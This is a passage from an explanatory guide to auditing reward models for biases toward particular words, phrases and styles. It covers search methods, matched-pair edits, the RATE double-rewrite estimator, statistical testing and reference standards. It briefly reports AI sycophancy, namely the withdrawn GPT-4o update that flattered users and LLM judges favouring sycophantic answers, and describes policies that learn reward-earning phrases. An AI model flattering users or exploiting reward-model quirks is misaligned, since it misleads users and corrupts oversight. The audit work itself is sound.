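To look for biases, they used a stricter filter. From 50 pairs, they kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human choice. A language model condensed the results into six suspected biases: padding, polished or prestigious language, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, assertive wording, and precise-sounding uncertainty. They later used this list to retrain reward models. Filtering for disagreement is sensible because it focuses on cases where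 the reward model may be wrong, though sometimes the human was wrong instead.

Two of the six are largely about vocabulary. To illustrate polished language, He and colleagues change "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". For assertive wording, they change "can" to "should". Many different words could express either style. The pooling step favours such broad descriptions, so a reward model's preference for one particular word would probably be merged into a larger group or discarded.

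### Looking inside the reward model

An auditor who has the reward model's weights can also examine its internal activity. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that represents this activity as a combination of a few features drawn from many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a web address or an apology.

Riggs and Brinkmann trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a reward model with about seven billion parameters, with 32,000 features per layer. Using the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest score gaps, they picked the 300 features that seemed to matter most by a fast approximation, then removed these one at a time to measure the effect on the score. Features for web addresses and for "I don't know" lowered scores, which fits the counts in the preference data. Other features raised scores when "No problem!" followed "Thank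 you", or when the response told the user "You're right". Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score.

Switching off the relevant features usually removed only part of an effect. Features for famous people and films seemed important too, but Riggs and Brinkmann could not use them to make edits that changed the score as expected. The reward model was weak by current standards, and it may have relied on cruder cues than a modern one would.

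It remains unclear whether sparse autoencoders find words and phrases that simpler methods miss. When a reader asked whether browsing high-scoring responses, guessing what they had in common and testing the guess would work as well, Riggs had not made that comparison. Wang and colleagues briefly tried sparse autoencoders and found them "not as fruitful" as their loop, though they still think the approach deserves study. He and colleagues cite newer projects from 2025 and 2026 that apply sparse autoencoders to reward models. Riggs also suggests using them to check what else an edit changed, which may be more practical. For example, the features could reveal that an auditor who shortened a response had accidentally removed its final full stop.

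### Choosing a method

| Method | What the auditor needs | Main cost | What it can reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word counts | Preference data, or responses with their scores | Almost none | Any word or phrase that is common enough in the data |
| Token search | The reward model's scores and its vocabulary | One short score per token for each prompt | Single words and fragments, as complete answers |
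| Language-model loop | The reward model's scores | Many rewrites and judge verdicts | Anything a language model can describe and add, including phrases absent from the samples |
| Trained explainer | The reward model's scores, and human choices to look for biases | Thousands of rewrites, and a few hours of training for each reward model | Differences between two real responses, mostly broad styles |
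| Sparse autoencoder | The reward model's weights | Training the autoencoders and interpreting features by hand | Patterns the reward model represents internally, including some that depend on context |

Counting is the obvious place to start because it takes little work and produces exact words. The loop is the best option for finding phrases nobody has thought of, and it works even if the auditor can only send text to the reward model and get scores back. Token search is most useful for words that carry meaning on their own, such as the names of groups, and least useful for words like "nuanced" that mostly matter in a sentence.

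The loop and the explainer often produce a description instead of a phrase. "Hope this helps!" is ready to test, but "polished or prestigious language" is not, because a rewrite in that style changes many words at once. The auditor has to break such a description into specific substitutions, such as "approximately" for "around" and "anticipate" for "expect", and test each one separately, though some may have no effect.

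## Building matched pairs and measuring the effect

Once an auditor has exact wording to test, such as "approximately" in place of "around", getting to an estimate takes five steps:

1. Collect responses to a range of prompts, preferably responses written by the policy that the developer is about to train.
2. Make a second version of each response with the wording added, removed or replaced.
3. Throw out pairs in which the edit failed or changed something else.
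4. Score both versions and subtract.
5. Average the differences and work out how much of the average could be chance.

Most of the difficulty lies in the second step, because few edits change only what the auditor meant to change.

### Three ways to make a pair

Direct substitution uses a short program to swap one word for another without changing the rest of the text, but the program ignores context. Replacing "intricate" with "complex" can produce "an complex problem". Replacing "underscore" with "stress" works when "underscore" is a verb, but makes an answer wrong when it means the character in a Python variable name. The measured effect also depends on the replacement. "Delve into" might score higher than "look into" and lower than "dig into", so neither comparison measures the effect of "delve" on its own.

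Insertion and deletion suit phrases that stand alone, like "Hope this helps!" They always change the length of the response, so the score difference includes any effect of length. A placebo edit, such as a different closing of the same length, can help separate that effect from the effect of the phrase. The auditor also needs a rule about position, because a closing line that reads naturally after an explanation reads oddly after a question to the user. Position may matter for single words too, since participants in Juzek and Ward's first study disliked the "delve" versions only when the word came in the first sentence.

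The third method is to have a language model rewrite the response. This works for words that can't be removed or replaced without rewording the sentence, but the model can also change other parts of the response. Wang and colleagues told their rewriters to keep the length, style and tone the same, and to leave even mistakes and harmful content in place unless the edit required otherwise.

*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) compared these methods on 200 online comments that mention Islam. The researchers wanted to know whether a toxicity classifier penalises comments merely for mentioning a religion, so each method had to remove every reference to Islam and keep the rest. Three of the researchers rated the results without knowing which method had produced them. They counted a pair as usable if the new comment was fluent, no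 longer referred to Islam, deserved the same toxicity label and had roughly the same meaning.

| Method | Fluent | Reference removed | Usable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% |
| Substitution | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Language-model rewriting | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% |

Deletion did badly because it left gaps in the sentences. For example, a complaint that an article never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim" became a complaint that it never mentioned "", "" or "". Substitution's lead over rewriting disappeared on three other topics, where each method produced usable pairs about 35% to 50% of the time, though the substitution samples had only 20 comments each.

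The choice of method also changed the measured effect. Among usable pairs, removing the reference to Islam lowered the toxicity score by 0.08 on average with substitution, 0.15 with rewriting and 0.17 with deletion. Substitution replaced Islam with Christianity, so the comment was still about religion, and the classifier may react to religion in general. The three averages also cover different sets of comments, because each method failed on different ones.

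Rewriters have improved a great deal since 2022. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the rewritten response contained the requested feature at least 91% of the time for 16 of the 17 features, and 99.7% of the time for "Hope this helps!" The exception was a vague feature, using long bullet points instead of short, punchy lines. It appeared in only 77% of the rewrites, and also in 30% of the originals. The two versions therefore differed in fewer than half of the pairs, so the average score difference would show only about half of the feature's effect.

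Removing a feature from a response seems to be harder than adding one. He and colleagues had a language model grade rewrites from 1 to 10 on whether they made the requested change and nothing else. With plain instructions, additions averaged 9.38 and removals 7.97. The averages rose to 9.60 and 9.32 when the researchers dropped features that didn't clearly distinguish the two responses and also gave the rewriter the exact passages to work on.

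For an exact phrase, a program can easily confirm that the phrase appears in only one version, list every other difference, and compare the lengths in tokens. A human or AI reader has to check grammar and meaning. Wang and colleagues also showed a language model pairs of responses and asked it to guess the feature under test. It usually guessed correctly, which suggests that no other change was more conspicuous.

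Discarding bad pairs leaves a sample that is not random. The comments on which deletion worked were mostly easy cases, and substitution succeeded on 98.5% of them. An auditor should report how many pairs failed and not count the failures as zeros. Liu and colleagues set a response's sensitivity to zero when they have no valid edit for it. That may be a sensible default when training a reward model, but in an audit it would pull the average towards no effect.

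The simplest policy is to make the edit with a program wherever the phrase allows it and to use a rewriter only for the rest. A programmed insertion adds only the phrase, so there are no hidden changes to correct for.

### Adding the phrase and removing it

An auditor can add a phrase to responses that lack it or remove it from responses that have it, and the two may give different answers. Suppose a policy ends 2% of its responses with "Hope this helps!", nearly all of them friendly how-to answers. Three averages are of interest, each calculated as the score with the phrase minus the score without it:

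- The effect *where the phrase occurs* is the average over the 2% of responses that already have it. The auditor removes the phrase from each.
- The effect *where it does not occur* is the average over the other 98%. The auditor adds the phrase to each.
- The *overall effect* is the average over all responses, or 0.02 times the first plus 0.98 times the second.

Statisticians call these the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) and the average treatment effect (ATE). The names come from medicine and public policy. *G-computation of average treatment effects on the treated and the untreated* (Wang, Nianogo and Arah, 2017) gives the example of a city that has run an anti-smoking campaign. The city needs the ATT to learn how the campaign affected the people it reached. A second city considering the same campaign needs the ATU, which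 estimates the effect on people the campaign has not reached.

A developer about to train a policy can use the effect where the phrase occurs to see whether the policy's present habit earns extra reward, and therefore whether training will tend to strengthen it. The effect where the phrase does not occur shows whether the policy would gain reward by spreading the phrase to other kinds of answer. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) similarly uses the effect on the untreated to plan the expansion of a programme. The overall effect compares a policy that always uses the phrase with one that never does. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) recommends the overall effect for decisions about treating everybody, but few developers are deciding whether to put "Hope this helps!" in every response.

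If how-to answers make up 2% of all answers, and the phrase raises their scores by 0.4 but lowers all other scores by 0.1, the overall effect is 0.02 × 0.4 − 0.98 × 0.1, or −0.09. An auditor who reported only this figure would conclude that the reward model slightly penalizes the phrase. Training could still make the phrase much more common in how-to answers.

Audits that only insert a phrase measure its effect on responses that did not already contain it. Wang and colleagues measured this effect when they found a score difference of about 0.92 for "Hope this helps!", since almost none of their sampled responses ended that way. To measure the effect on responses that already contain the phrase, they would have had to keep sampling until they had enough of them.

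Careless edits can also create a gap between the effect of adding a feature and the effect of removing it. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the user asks "Why are waves always on land?" and the feature is a clarifying question about which kind of wave the user means. Adding this question to a poor answer raised its score by 2.47, while removing it from a good answer lowered the score by only 0.31. The reward model may reward the clarifying question more in a poor answer. But the rewriter also deleted a pointless line about water waves on the moon to make room for it, and that deletion probably accounts for some of the 2.47 increase.

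### Why one rewrite is biased

Language models make unrequested changes when they rewrite text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever change they had asked for. When a response was a question, the rewriter often answered it. If the reward model gives tidier text higher scores, a rewrite that adds a phrase will score higher than the original even if the phrase has no effect. A rewrite that removes a phrase will also score higher, which makes it look as if the phrase lowered the score.

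The obvious response is to find a better rewriter or write stricter instructions. Reber and colleagues instead rewrite the text a second time. Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator or RATE, asks the language model to undo the change it has just made, then compares the two rewrites with each other. Take these invented scores:

| Version | Has the phrase | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
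| Original | No | 1.0 |
| First rewrite | Yes | 1.5 |
| Second rewrite | No | 1.3 |

The single-rewrite estimate is 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, and the double-rewrite estimate is 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2. The original and the second rewrite both lack the phrase, so the 0.3 difference between their scores must come from other changes. Both rewrites presumably had much the same tidying, so comparing them cancels out its effect.

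RATE does this for every response and averages the results. Averaging separately over the responses that originally contained the phrase and those that did not gives the phrase's effect in each group.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions. They divide a response's features into three groups: the one under test, the ones that rewriting never alters (the topic, for example), and the ones that it may alter, such as spelling. The first assumption is that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether it is adding the phrase or removing it, the alterable features of the new text are a fresh draw from the same distribution. The second assumption is that these features simply add to the score:

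score = f(phrase, fixed features) + g(alterable features)

The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

[f(with phrase) + average g] − [f(without phrase) + average g] = f(with phrase) − f(without phrase)

This is the effect the auditor wants. If the responses are also an independent random sample and the scores are bounded, RATE's estimates are correct on average, and their error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Reber and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient, to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer. They don't argue that the conditions always hold.

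The assumptions behind the double-rewrite estimate probably fail sometimes. Suppose the tidying in each rewrite adds another 0.15 and the phrase is really worth 0.35. The first rewrite, which adds the phrase, would score 1.0 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 1.5, and the second, which removes it, would score 1.0 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.3. These are the scores in the table, but the double-rewrite estimate of 0.2 is too low. A third rewrite that puts the phrase back would help to tell the two cases apart, because it would score about 1.5 if the first rewrite had done all the tidying and about 1.8 if each rewrite added more.

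He and colleagues found that removals are less precise than additions, which also counts against the first assumption, although they made the two kinds of edit on different responses. The second assumption fails if a phrase raises the reward more in a sloppy answer than in a polished one. RATE would then measure the phrase's effect in polished text, since both versions have been through the rewriter.

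### Testing RATE

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on effects whose true size they knew. They took film reviews, added typos only to those that began with a vowel, and estimated how much beginning with a vowel changed the scores from the reward model FsfairX. The true effect should be about zero. One misspelled review that began with a vowel scored −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also removed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting it again to begin with a vowel left the score at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for this review is −2.0, and the double-rewrite estimate is zero.

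Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate and the difference in average scores between the two groups of reviews both became more negative as the researchers added more typos. RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

A second test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length on its scores, which should again be very small. The researchers selected about 9,000 reviews in 11 different ways, ranging from a selection where half of the positive and half of the negative reviews were long to one where all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The plain comparison attributed the effect of sentiment to length, so its estimate grew as the two became more correlated. Both rewriting methods gave estimates close to zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and RATE's did not. A third test used 5,148 responses and the reward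 model ArmoRM to estimate the effect of helpfulness, which should be positive. As the researchers increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity, RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant, while the plain comparison's grew.

With real reward models and unaltered data, the plain comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also compared FsfairX with a reward model that the company NCSOFT designed to correct several of FsfairX's biases, including a preference for length. By RATE's estimate, the new model reduced the length preference less than it had seemed to, and may have started to penalise complexity.

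The scores they publish for eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer forum show how large the correction can be. They list ArmoRM's scores for each original answer, its rewrite to a different length, and the rewrite back. Averaged over the eight, the estimated effect of being longer is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double rewrite. On average, the four short answers scored 0.025 higher after being lengthened and shortened again, while the four long ones scored 0.009 lower after being shortened and lengthened again.

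These eight answers also suggest a weakness in RATE. One short original lists "Smaller form factors available" as an advantage of solid-state drives. After the answer is lengthened and then shortened, that point still has an added clause comparing the drives with older ones. If the second rewrite doesn't fully undo the first, the two rewrites differ less in length than they should, and RATE will underestimate the effect of length. The conclusion that length bias is mostly an artefact therefore needs a check on the lengths of the rewrites. This problem doesn't arise when testing for an exact phrase, because a rewrite either contains the phrase or doesn't.

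The second rewrite doubles the cost of rewriting, but that cost is small. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Bharadwaj and colleagues built their matched pairs with the same procedure. Wang and colleagues compared originals with single rewrites and relied on agreement among three rewriting models. This protects against one model's quirks, but not against changes that all three tend to make, such as correcting typos.

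### From eight differences to a p-value

Suppose an auditor adds a phrase to the responses to eight prompts and gets score differences of 0.6, 0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0.5, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The mean difference is 0.25. Six of the eight differences are positive, so the skew is 75%.

Would another eight prompts give a similar mean? The standard deviation of the differences measures how much they vary. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.54. Dividing by 7, one less than the number of pairs, and taking the square root gives 0.278. The standard error of the mean is then 0.278 / √8 = 0.098, and the test statistic is

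t = mean / standard error = 0.25 / 0.098 ≈ 2.5

If the phrase had no effect on average, eight pairs would produce a t at least this far from zero, in either direction, about 4% of the time (p = 0.038). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.48, so the effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

The test uses only the difference within each pair, so variation in scores between prompts doesn't affect it. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 from one prompt to the next, an analysis that treated the two versions as unrelated samples would have a standard error of 1.0, ten times as large, and would not detect the effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same question-by-question comparison for testing one language model against another. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), careful pairing and averaging can reveal differences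 several times smaller. A rewriter produces a different text each time, so an auditor who uses one can also average over several rewrites of each response.

The p-value is right only if the eight differences are independent. Suppose they came from only four prompts with two answers each, and the two answers to each prompt gave similar differences: 0.6 and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, −0.1 and −0.2. The auditor then has four observations, one average per prompt. The mean is still 0.25, but t falls to 1.7 and p rises to about 0.19. With larger samples, the auditor can use a clustered standard error or resample whole prompts instead of single pairs.

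### Correcting for the number of phrases

A p-value of 0.038 would be modest evidence if the auditor had tested only this phrase, but auditors usually start with a list of phrases. If none of 20 phrases has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Here that gives 20 × 0.038 = 0.76, far above the 0.05 threshold. The phrase would have needed an uncorrected p-value below 0.0025 to pass. Seventeen pairs with the same mean and spread would have been just enough.

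Holm's method gives the same protection and is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the phrases that the auditor flags. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/20, and flags the first k phrases. Our phrase would pass only if at least 15 of the other 19 also had p-values of 0.05 or less. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening, where a false alarm only leads to another test. Bonferroni or Holm is better when the auditor plans to announce that a reward model has a particular preference.

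All three methods require counting every test that was run. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects across every comparison the user runs, including those the user might not want to report. Testing 20 phrases on each of five topics makes 100 tests, and estimating separate effects for adding and removing each phrase makes 200. Phrases that the auditor found by searching the same responses also need to be tested on fresh prompts, because correcting for 20 phrases doesn't account for the thousands of others that the search considered but didn't select.

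Wang and colleagues had three p-values for each feature, one per rewriting model. They wanted evidence that an effect was real for at least two of the three models, so they took the middle p-value, doubled it, and multiplied the result by 17, the number of features. P-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.4 would give 2 × 0.0002 × 17 = 0.0068, which is below their threshold of 0.01 even though one rewriter showed no significant effect.

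### Comparing reward models with different scales

A score difference of 0.25 cannot be compared directly across reward models because their scales differ. FsfairX gave the film reviews scores like −7.6 and −5.1. ArmoRM's scores for the forum answers lie between about 0.08 and 0.17, so a bonus of 0.25 would be larger than the whole range. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't solve this. Applied to ArmoRM, it would turn the gap between the best and worst of those answers into a 52% preference for the best, which reflects the units more than how much better ArmoRM rates that answer.

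To compare effects across reward models, researchers usually divide each effect by a standard deviation, as Reber and colleagues do when they report Cohen's d. If a phrase adds 0.25 in a reward model whose ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, the standardised effect is 0.1. If it adds 0.02 in a model with a standard deviation of 0.04, the effect is 0.5. Assuming scores are normally distributed, the phrase would raise a response from the 50th percentile to the 54th in the first model and to the 69th in the second. Both models should score the same pairs, or the comparison will also include differences between the prompts.

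The auditor has to say which standard deviation this is. The spread among different responses to the same prompt is the most useful for predicting what a policy will learn, because those responses compete in training. The spread across all prompts may be much wider, because some prompts get higher scores whatever the answer, and dividing by it would make the phrase look less important. Some software divides by the standard deviation of the differences instead. In the eight-pair example this gives 0.25 / 0.278 = 0.9, which looks very large, but it measures how consistent the effect is, not its size relative to ordinary differences in quality.

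Standardising the bonus is useful for comparisons, but to predict how common a phrase will become, the developer still needs the raw bonus and the penalty weight β used with that reward model.

### When the mean and the skew disagree

The skew needs no rescaling, so it is useful for comparing reward models, but it ignores the size of each difference. If a phrase raises the scores of nine responses by 0.1 each and lowers the score of the tenth response by 2.0, the skew is 90% but the mean difference is −0.11. A cheerful closing could easily produce this pattern, because it is harmless in most answers but very inappropriate in a reply about a bereavement. If the phrase instead raises four scores by 1.0 each and lowers six by 0.1 each, the skew is only 40% but the mean is 0.34. A policy that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt would learn to use the phrase on the four prompts where it raises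 the score.

The skew also needs more data because it ignores the sizes of the differences. Six positive differences out of eight is unremarkable, since eight tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. The t-test on the same eight pairs gave a p-value of 4%.

Ties are a smaller problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues' formula counts a pair towards the skew only if the difference is above zero, so a tie counts as a preference for the version without the feature. Exact ties are more common than one might expect because developers often run reward models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 1/32 between 4 and 8. A phrase that should raise the score by 0.01 could leave most scores in that range unchanged, and the skew would then make the phrase appear to lower the score.

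## Deciding whether a preference is an error

If an audit finds that a reward model gives higher scores to answers ending in "Hope this helps!", and the result survives every statistical correction, the auditor still doesn't know whether the reward model is wrong. As with an exam question that shows DIF, someone has to decide whether the difference is justified, and that takes a reference standard. The three main candidates are that the wording should make no difference, that the reward model should match ordinary people's choices, and that it should match the considered judgement of experts.

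These standards can disagree about the same phrase. In this invented example, each figure is the share of matched pairs in which the version with the wording wins:

| Wording | Reward model | Ordinary users | Professional editors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | 62% | 60% | 35% |
| "Delve into" instead of "look into" | 50% | 51% | 20% |

If wording should make no difference, the reward model is wrong about the closing and right about "delve". It is right about both if the standard is what ordinary users prefer, and wrong about both if the standard is what editors prefer. Having no preference can therefore be an error, as it is for "delve" by the editors' standard. The users' near-even split on "delve" is realistic, given how little Juzek and Ward's participants favoured such words, but the editors' figures are guesses.

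### No preference at all

The case for requiring a reward model to score both versions equally is strongest when they tell the user the same thing. Any consistent score difference is then an error, so the auditor doesn't need raters. Requiring equal scores also guards against overuse. Raters see a phrase only once, but training with even a slight bonus can make a model use it habitually, so a developer might want no bonus even for a closing that most people mildly enjoy.

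Few words are interchangeable. Changing "can" to "should" turns an option into advice, and a good reward model ought to score the two versions differently. Before calling a preference an error, the auditor has to argue that the difference in wording is irrelevant, which is often the point in dispute.

*EVALUESTEER* (2025) applies this kind of test to broad styles, checking whether each one wins significantly more or less than 50% of the time when the reward model has no information about the user. All the reward models favoured responses that were longer, colder or more formal, and harder to read. A 50% win rate is a reasonable default target for an unknown user, but the wrong one for someone who has asked for simple language. It also doesn't prove that a model has no preference, since opposite effects on different answers can cancel out.

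### What ordinary people choose

Developers train reward models to predict human choices, and most chatbots are for ordinary people. If those people like a friendly sign-off, an auditor seems to have little reason to overrule them.

*BiasReducer* (2026) uses this standard in a test set called Arena-StyleConflict. The set draws on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' answers. In each pair, one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but the user chose the shorter one. A reward model that scores the longer response higher therefore contradicts the user's choice. However, a reward model that always scored the shorter response higher would be right on every pair, so the set can detect a preference for length that is too strong but not one that is too weak.

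The standard also depends on which people the auditor asks. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven preference datasets in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. On Reddit, informal language or slang raised a response's chance of winning by seven percentage points, with length held constant. In PRISM, where people talked to chatbots about values and controversial topics, a neutral and formal tone raised it by nine points. A reward model that prefers "kids" to "children" could therefore match the Reddit preferences but contradict those in PRISM.

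Closings may be just as sensitive to the audience. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had an AI model label which response in each pair showed more of a trait, then compared the labels with human choices. Their measure, *strength*, equals the number of pairs in which people chose the response with more of the trait, minus the number in which they chose the other, divided by all pairs. In Chatbot Arena data, ending with a follow-up question had a strength of −0.03, so people rejected such endings slightly more often than they chose them. PRISM participants preferred more polite and less casual language than Arena users did.

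Asking people what they value in general is a poor substitute for watching them choose. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 PRISM participants who had said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, before rating responses out of 100. The survey did not mention length, but participants gave 5.6 more points to a response one standard deviation longer than the others to the same prompt. Refusals and disclaimers such as "as an AI" lowered ratings by about two points per standard deviation. People who said they cared more about a quality gave only slightly more weight to the text feature meant to represent it. But some of those features represented the qualities poorly, so this may not mean that people misjudge what they value.

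Specific requests were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave less weight to length. An auditor who wants to know whether people like "Hope this helps!" should therefore show them the phrase, or at least ask about it, instead of asking whether they value friendliness.

### What experts choose

Experts may notice faults that other readers miss, especially in stock phrases they have often seen. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 graduates of leading creative-writing programmes and 516 other college-educated readers compare short literary excerpts by people and by AI models, without knowing which was which. When the models had only instructions and examples, the published odds ratios imply that the trained writers judged the AI excerpt better written about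 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%.

The trained writers also agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. On writing quality, Cohen's κ (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.41 for the trained writers and 0.08 for the general readers. Agreement that low makes the general readers' verdict on any single pair nearly useless, although their average over many pairs is still somewhat informative.

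*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) suggests that experts recognised AI text by its clichés, awkward phrasing and ornamental language. Word choice probably explains only part of their reaction. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that measurable features of style, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for 16% of the link between how detectable an AI excerpt was and how much the experts disliked it. The experts had also written the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own. Loyalty to their profession doesn't fully explain their preferences, because they preferred the AI excerpt 58% of the time when the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works.

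Literary fiction is an extreme case. On everyday chatbot prompts, experts and other people seem to differ only in degree. In 10,000 pairs that both groups had judged, Findeis and colleagues found that preference for formal language had a strength of 0.10 to 0.11 among experts and 0.12 to 0.13 among the others. Expert judgment is also harder to defend as the standard for a recipe or a bus timetable, where the user's own taste seems to be what counts.

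OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a choice between these standards. Before the company updated GPT-4o in April 2025, a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update, but began to withdraw it three days later because the model was flattering people and validating their doubts and anger. The company's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Such rules are another form of considered judgement, and an auditor can apply them without convening a panel if they cover the wording in question.

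### Comparing reward models with people

The most direct comparison on matched pairs comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who tested five features with 100 questions each:

- Length: the same answer with more words.
- Structure: lists instead of prose.
- Jargon: technical terms instead of plain ones.
- Sycophancy: more agreement with the user.
- Vagueness: many general claims instead of a few specific ones.

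The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing. GPT-4o wrote the answers and rewrote each one twice, following RATE. Three people judged each pair, and their majority verdict was the standard. Four reward models and three language models used as evaluators (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then judged the same pairs.

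Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. One is the skew, which they calculate for people as well as for models. The other is *miscalibration*, the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree:

miscalibration = (1/N) · sum over i of |Mᵢ − Hᵢ|

Mᵢ is 1 if the model prefers the version with the feature and 0 otherwise, and Hᵢ is the same for the human majority. Miscalibration can be high even when the model and people have the same skew. For example, if the model prefers the jargon version only in pairs 1 and 2 of four, and people prefer it only in pairs 3 and 4, both have a skew of 50%, but the miscalibration is 100%.

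These are the averages for the four reward models:

| Feature | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Miscalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% (implied by the average) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below the human figure | About 50% | 40.6% |

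Across the five features, the reward models contradicted the human majority 39.4% of the time.

Judging the reward models against human choices instead of against indifference reverses the verdict on two features, jargon and structure. The models look almost indifferent to jargon, but people rejected the jargon version about four times out of five. The models favor lists about as strongly as they could, but people chose lists just as often.

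People also disagree with each other, so the 39.4% is not an error rate. Bharadwaj and colleagues score a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, since they would be unanimous a quarter of the time. Actual agreement averaged 71.9% for length, 74.1% for sycophancy and 77.3% for jargon. A second panel might therefore reverse many of the majority verdicts.

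If two panels each preferred the jargon version in 20.9% of pairs, independently of each other, they would disagree on roughly 33% of pairs (2 × 0.209 × 0.791). The reward models' disagreement rate of over 50% is well above that. For sycophancy, where people split about evenly, two independent panels would disagree on about half of the pairs, so the reward models' 40.6% is no evidence of error. Comparing skews is safer, because random disagreement tends to average out over many pairs.

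The average also mixes two standards. Paid online participants in the US and UK judged four of the features, but three of the study's own authors judged vagueness because the questions needed specialist knowledge. Their agreement was the highest, at 85.7%, but they knew what the study was about. The four reward models aren't independent examples either, since their developers trained them all on the same preference dataset, Skywork.

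Jargon is the feature closest to word choice, and the other four are broader. Even the jargon rewrites change most of the words. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise, blood pressure and body weight becomes one with the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". People might reject that rewrite but not mind a single word like "utilize".

### Did the training data teach the preference?

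To trace the preferences to their source, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response contained jargon, it was the chosen one 54.4% of the time, and when only one contained a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. A reward model could therefore lower its loss a little by favouring either feature.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then calculated how strongly the difference in a feature between two responses correlated with the choice between them. On the matched pairs, the correlation averaged +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. They conclude that reward models may amplify slight imbalances in their training data into much stronger preferences.

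Reward models may amplify some preferences in their training data, but the jargon figures don't look like amplification. The reward models preferred jargon in 47.5% of the matched pairs, compared with 54.4% in the training data. The human preference for jargon fell much further, from 54.4% in the training data to 20.9% in the matched pairs. In ordinary responses, jargon often accompanies real expertise, and the original judges may have been choosing the expertise. A rewrite adds only the jargon, which people usually reject and the reward models often don't. If so, the reward models failed to separate jargon from expertise. The human figure may also have fallen because the two groups of judges were different people, or because, as Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest, a feature is more noticeable when it is the main difference between two responses.

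Jargon probably contributes little to the +0.36. For a feature that is either present or absent, with the two responses in random order, the correlation equals twice the skew minus one. The reward models' correlation is therefore −0.05 for jargon and +0.79 for structure, where people agree with them.

### Using a language model as the judge

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so auditors often ask a language model which version is better. The search that found "Hope this helps!" used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. Such a judge can compare thousands of pairs in an afternoon, but it is only a proxy for one of the three standards and may have its own preferences.

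Sycophancy is the clearest example. The three evaluators that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the more sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about 50% of the time. The reward models were close to the human rate. An auditor who used the evaluators as the standard would conclude that the reward models were not sycophantic enough.

That mistake would at least produce a visible disagreement. But if a reward model and a judge both prefer a phrase in 80% of pairs and people are indifferent to it, the audit will find nothing wrong. For this reason, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that agreement between a judge and the model it checks is not independent verification.

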